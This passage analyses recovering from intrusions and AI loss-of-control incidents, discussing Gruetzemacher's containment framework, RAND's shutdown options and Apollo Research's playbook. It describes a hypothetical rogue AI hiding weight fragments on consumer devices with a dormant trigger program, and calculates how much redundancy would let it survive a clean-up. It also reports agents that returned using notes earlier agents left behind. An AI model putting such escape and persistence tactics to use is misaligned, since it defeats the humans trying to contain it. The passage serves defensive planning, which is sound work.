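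Even a certain return has a date, and "only an interval" treats an hour and ten years as the same thing.

### Why an interval can be worth having

Recovery can be worthwhile even while the adversary holds footholds elsewhere, because working systems have value while they work. If they earn the company v a day, stay usable for U days and cost C to rebuild, the rebuild pays for itself when vU > C. If v is $50,000 and C is $1 million (both invented figures), the valve maker breaks even after 20 days. In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, Jackson (2026) makes a related case to governments that resilience and risk management belong at the core of national AI strategy.

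This reply fails when a single lapse does permanent damage. Restoring OPM's personnel systems could not undo the theft of people's fingerprints. If the valve maker puts its next designs on the rebuilt server and the spies return on day 21, the company will have paid for the rebuild and still lost the designs. It would do better to restore the ordering system first and keep the designs offline until it has more reason to trust the network.

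Another reply is that each return takes effort and resources from the adversary. SecureWorks' client forced its intruders to prepare a whole new attack, and there is no sign that they gained anything from it. In the FlipIt game, an attacker gives up when a takeover requires more resources than the control is worth. But a worm needs almost no resources to copy itself, and an AI agent on stolen computers needs little more. OpenAI's agents also found previously unknown flaws by themselves, and such flaws have been among the most expensive things an intruder can use up. The effort also doesn't deter an adversary that wants the contest, as the Russians in the State Department's network may have.

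The defender can also argue that a closed way in stays closed, though this argument works best for a small system that rarely changes, such as a server that only signs certificates. If the valve maker's network had seven ways in, and the company closed each one after the intruders used it, they could return at most seven times. But a network gains new ways in whenever someone installs software, restoring an old backup can reopen one that the company had closed, and no patch stops a person from opening an attachment.

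### Gruetzemacher's framework for AI loss of control

The same problem appears on a much larger scale in plans for an AI system that escapes human control. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) covers incidents in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. It adapts the sequence from NIST's 2012 guide into detection, verification, response and recovery. Response consists of containment followed by "threat neutralization", the paper's term for eradication. The framework concentrates on response and recovery.

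Containment works by taking away what an AI system needs to run. Gruetzemacher lists data centres, networks, autonomous robots, factories and power, and sorts the measures into three classes:

- **Class 0** affects no more than about one data centre.
- **Class 1** restricts critical infrastructure, for example by shutting down groups of data centres or parts of the network.
- **Class 2** shuts down critical infrastructure such as power across wide areas, and would probably harm billions of people by disrupting food, water and medical supplies.

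Authorities should use a class only when the damage from the incident is roughly as great as the damage the measures would do.

Gruetzemacher also separates adversarial incidents from accidental ones, in which several AI systems interact too fast for people to intervene, or people depend on AI too heavily to turn it off. For the fast interactions, he recommends automatic circuit breakers like those that halt stock trading. The sceptical argument has little force there, because no adversary is learning from each removal. Operators may only have to disable whatever let the systems trigger each other. Against an AI that resists, he wants measures that escalate and stay in force until someone has verified that the threat is gone.

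### Do the framework's claims fit together?

Gruetzemacher argues that recovery can begin while an AI system survives, provided it can no longer operate freely: "Containment alone is sufficient for pursuing Recovery". Recovery will be easier and less painful once the threat is neutralised, however, and lifting containment before then "essentially resets the clock".

Read literally, these claims conflict. If recovery means lifting containment, containment can't be sufficient for it, because lifting it would reset the clock. The claims are consistent only if recovery can begin while containment stays in force. Gruetzemacher seems to mean this, since in his example authorities restore the power but leave the networks disconnected, and the AI may remain contained. Disconnecting the networks takes away the AI's freedom to operate temporarily, whereas neutralisation would do so permanently.

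On this reading, containment is enough for anything people can restore while it stays in place. They could get back lighting, refrigeration and water pumps, but not card payments or the software that schedules deliveries. The valve maker made the same distinction when it ran its ordering system on a restricted network. At that point people have recovered a society without an internet, and a government that called this "recovery" without qualification would mislead its citizens.

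The "reset" is also inexact. An AI that comes back has learned from its failed attempt, as Gruetzemacher himself notes, so the defenders could be in a worse position than before. But they have learned too, and may have closed its original escape route. They can also lift containment in stages, so that a mistake resets one region rather than the whole world. Similarly, he suggests restarting individual machines in a diagnostic "safe mode" until the checks are complete.

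Waiting for complete neutralisation has its own cost, because the containment measures do damage every day. Let c be that daily damage, s the chance that a copy of the AI survives somewhere, and K the cost if it returns once containment ends. If a day's search removes a share r of the remaining risk, another day of containment is worthwhile when:

r × s × K > c

With invented figures of $10 billion for c, $1 trillion for K and 5% for r, this holds while s is above 20%. If the search began with a 50% chance that a copy had survived, the authorities would lift containment after about 18 days, when that chance had fallen to 20%, because another day of shutdown would cost more than the expected loss it prevented. If a return could kill everyone, K would have no sensible limit, and the authorities would keep containment in place until it threatened a comparable loss itself.

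### The dormant copies

To show why neutralisation could be hard, Gruetzemacher imagines an AI that splits its weights into pieces before containment and hides them on many consumer devices. A small program monitors the news and other messages. When these suggest that the authorities are relaxing containment, the program sends a prompt that the AI wrote in advance, and the AI starts running again across the devices.

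Nobody has shown that an AI system can do this, and Gruetzemacher notes that it would take long-term planning and many stolen credentials. He also concedes that a model spread over home devices would need too much computation and respond too slowly. Storing the model on the devices and reassembling it on one powerful machine would be more practical.

Splitting the weights would make them much harder to notice. The 119-gigabyte model from Palisade's tests would make 1,000 files of 119 megabytes, each about the size of a short video.

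But splitting also helps defenders. If the model needs all its pieces, they only have to destroy every copy of one piece, rather than find every foothold as they would to evict a spy. Suppose the AI keeps each of the 1,000 pieces on five devices, and a worldwide clean-up wipes 30% of the devices at random. The chance that all five copies of a given piece are wiped is 0.3^5, or about 0.24%, so the chance that all 1,000 pieces survive is only about 9%. The AI can respond by keeping ten copies of each piece, which would raise that chance to more than 99%.

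The small program is the weaker part of the plan because it needs a device to run on and news from outside. Defenders could exploit this by reconnecting one isolated region, letting its devices receive reports that the crisis was over, and watching for any program that activated. If none did, that would be weak evidence for lifting containment elsewhere, since the AI could have told its program to wait a year.

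Gruetzemacher says one sure method is to leave some or all of the containment measures in place indefinitely. He expects the AI would then keep quiet and people would be tempted to reconnect. Replacing the network and computing equipment would give nearly complete confidence, but he doubts anyone would do it unless the incident had already come close to destroying civilisation. The valve maker faced the same choice with its VPN appliance, which cost $20,000 to replace.

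### RAND on shutting down the internet

The research organisation RAND has studied whether such containment is possible. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) assumes that an AI threatens an imminent catastrophe and has spread around the world or soon will. It examines measures that the United States might be able to take alone and at short notice, two of which could themselves cause immense harm.

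One option is to shut down the internet. The large networks that make it up exchange announcements of which addresses they can reach. If all the biggest providers withdrew those announcements at once, most of the internet would become unreachable, but many of these providers are outside the United States. Another target is the system that turns names into numerical addresses. Twelve organisations run its central servers, and nine have their headquarters in the United States. Other computers keep copies of the records, so names would keep working for about a day, and an AI could use the numerical addresses instead. Crews could also disconnect the 10 to 20 largest exchange points and important groups of undersea cables. This would disrupt most traffic, but private links and satellites would remain.

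Each of these methods would at best "contain, but not eradicate" the AI. People would have to remove it by some other means and organise the work without the internet. Sites that disconnected to escape the Morris worm faced the same problem on a smaller scale. A worldwide shutdown would also interrupt finance, traffic control, public safety and the control of industrial equipment, and Vermeer warns of massive economic harm unless societies prepare first.

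Vermeer also considers exploding nuclear weapons high above the Earth to damage electronics on the ground with an electromagnetic pulse. Covering a tenth of the world's land with a strong enough pulse might take about 150 explosions, and other nuclear powers could mistake them for an attack. Buildings would shield many machines, so the AI might restore itself from backups before people regained the electricity and computers they needed to fight it.

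The remaining option is to release AI tools against the rogue AI. "Digital vermin" would copy themselves widely and use up the computing power the rogue AI needs, while a "hunter/killer" AI would find and delete it. Vermeer suggests that the vermin might not have an off switch, because the rogue AI could exploit one and recovery after the crisis might be a secondary concern. That could make sense if the alternative is extinction, but people would then have a second self-copying program to remove before they could trust their computers.

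Gruetzemacher, who reviewed Vermeer's paper before publication, would use these tools for neutralisation and not for containment, because they can't quickly cut off an AI's power or connections. But a tool that spreads over the internet to hunt an AI can't reach it once containment has disconnected the internet. People would have to either release the tool before containment, as in one sequence Vermeer describes, or install it separately on each isolated network.

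Vermeer concludes that existing tools probably offer no reliable solution, so prevention is most important. Gruetzemacher is more hopeful. He wants governments to build physical shutdown controls that no software can bypass, and to secure supplies of food, medicine and power so that a shutdown does less harm. These preparations would lower the daily damage c in the calculation above, so authorities could keep searching for longer before they reconnected anything.

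### Emergency plans and Apollo Research's playbook

RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) deals with less extreme measures. It calls firewalls, malware detection and similar tools essential but possibly insufficient. Somani and colleagues warn that containment may fail if an AI gains control of significant resources before anyone notices. Companies' safety frameworks also lack a clear threshold for when an incident should trigger an emergency response. Somani and colleagues recommend that developers prepare rapid, flexible containment measures and hold regular exercises.

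RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes an exercise in which participants acted as senior US security officials during a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents. They found that they needed to know who was behind the attack before they could shape an international response. Who is behind an attack also affects how the intruders can be removed. OpenAI could lock away the weights of the agents that attacked Hugging Face only after it worked out that the agents were its own.

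Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) read 130 works for a playbook on loss of control, published by Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deceptive and dangerous behaviour. They found 12 scenarios concrete enough to compare. In eight, which they call "bounded" loss of control, people could eventually contain the AI, perhaps with great losses. The other four ended in human extinction. One bounded scenario, taken from another publication, comes close to describing a failed cleanup. An AI locks administrators out of critical systems, and hospitals and ports slow drastically. People take the systems offline, but the AI resists removal and recovery is slow.

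Stix and colleagues rate each scenario by its severity and its "persistence", by which they mean how hard it is to stop the AI and the harm already under way, not a foothold that survives a restart. They compare this to stopping a row of dominoes halfway without standing the fallen ones up again, so the rating covers containment but not restoration. Because they also use the same estimate of economic damage for both ratings, their chart can't distinguish an incident that is hard to stop from one that is easy to stop but takes years to repair.

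Most of the playbook is about prevention. It advises limiting where organisations use AI systems, what those systems can reach and what they are allowed to do. Stix and colleagues expect competition to erode these limits. They then want society to keep the danger in "perennial suspension" through testing, monitoring and emergency plans, but leave the details of those plans to others. This resembles Gruetzemacher's indefinite containment, except that the suspension comes before a disaster and the AI keeps working. In both, safety depends on effort that never ends, as it already does for security staff at the valve maker, though with much less at stake there.

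### One clean organisation among infected ones

Imagine that the valve maker has removed every foothold from its own network, while intruders remain in its supplier, several customers and perhaps its telephone company. It can recover under these conditions, provided that it:

- controls all its own machines and accounts
- has replaced every secret that a partner's network might have exposed
- gives its partners no connection that would let someone in without a new attack
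- finds and removes new infections faster than they spread

The last condition comes from the infection model, in which outside pressure keeps the number of infections from staying at zero. The company can therefore aim for a network where intruders get in occasionally, reach little and don't stay, but it shouldn't promise that nobody will get in.

The valve maker also has to treat services it doesn't control as hostile where it can. If staff encrypt the drawings before sending them, an intruder at the telephone company can see that a file has passed but can't read it. This is harder to do with a service that decides who may log in. If intruders controlled the valve maker's cloud login provider, they could get into its systems whenever they liked, so cleaning its own machines would not amount to a recovery.

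None of this shows that the industry has recovered. If each of 20 connected companies has a 95% chance of being clean, independently of the others, the chance that all 20 are clean is 36%. Each company could reasonably claim that its own network was clean while a regulator reasonably believed that the intruders were still in at least one of the companies.

### Stored copies after every running copy has stopped

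Defenders might stop every running copy of an AI agent while its weights remain on disks somewhere. A stored file can't do anything by itself, but it becomes a foothold if something or someone can start it, such as a scheduled task, a waiting program like Gruetzemacher's, or an accomplice with access to a suitable machine.

A developer with the only copies of a model can lock them away, but nobody can delete every copy of an open-weight model, so recovery can't depend on doing so. The organisation needs to make sure that no stored copy can start on its own machines, and that a copy started elsewhere has no better way in than any other attacker.

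The agent's notes may be more dangerous than its weights, because notes from the last intrusion might contain the valve maker's passwords, while a freshly downloaded open-weight model does not. OpenAI's agents used material that earlier agents had left behind to return a second time.

*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* warns that replacing the model doesn't end such an incident. It advises investigators to record the state of everything that shapes an agent's behaviour, including its start-up instructions, plugins, tools and stored memories, and to rebuild each part from a protected, known-good source. It then advises staff to replace the credentials, check the rules that limit what agents may do, and run tests before gradually restoring the agents' network access. The paper also assumes that an attack may target the backups. It would bar ordinary agents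 from the accounts that manage backups, stop agents from deleting old backups in bulk, and keep at least one copy offline or under separate administration.

An organisation that has done all this has recovered, even though the weights still exist. It can't claim that the rest of the world has recovered, because someone elsewhere may start another copy at any time. That remaining risk could justify continued limits on computing power if the AI is as dangerous as the one Gruetzemacher describes, but it adds little to the risk every company already faces if the AI is no more capable than many public models.

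### An agent that returns faster than defenders can rebuild

The case against recovery is strongest when the agent takes over a rebuilt machine before the team has finished the next one. If a machine stays clean for time t after returning to service, and the team then needs time R to detect the agent and rebuild, the machine is clean and working for t/(t + R) of the time.

| Time to detect and rebuild | Time until the agent returns | Share of time clean and working |
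|---|---|---|
| 6 hours | 2 hours | 25% |
| 10 minutes | 2 hours | 92% |
| 10 minutes | 5 minutes | 33% |

A company could get from 25% to 92% by preparing clean images that install in minutes, as Castro and Liskov's replicas do, and by noticing each intrusion almost at once. But the agent would probably get faster too, which would erase the gain. Finding a way in may take hours the first time, but an agent that has saved the steps can repeat them in minutes. Adding staff wouldn't help much either, because the agent would reinfect the machines they rebuilt within hours.

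The defenders can avoid a race with the agent by rebuilding on a disconnected network that it can't reach. As long as no copy is running inside that network, the agent can't return during the rebuild, so it doesn't matter whether the work takes six hours or six weeks. The defenders also have to close the way in before they reconnect. If they don't, the rebuilt systems will stay clean for only two hours after reconnection.

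Recovery therefore requires a place to rebuild that the agent can't enter, a trusted baseline that it hasn't altered, and either a fix for the way it got in or some other means of making its next attempt take much longer. Customers must also be able to wait during the rebuild. The valve maker can take orders by telephone for a while, but a hospital or a telephone company can disconnect only part of its network. Gruetzemacher expects a loss of digital infrastructure lasting only days to cause severe shortages of goods.

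Recovery is not meaningful when defenders can't find the intruder's way in and can't do without the connection. They can still run a few essential services on machines that restart every few minutes, hold nothing secret and have no authority over other systems. They can also keep offline copies of their data and of clean software, so they can rebuild if someone later finds the flaw. These measures would keep patients alive and some goods moving, but they are containment, and managers should not report them as recovery.
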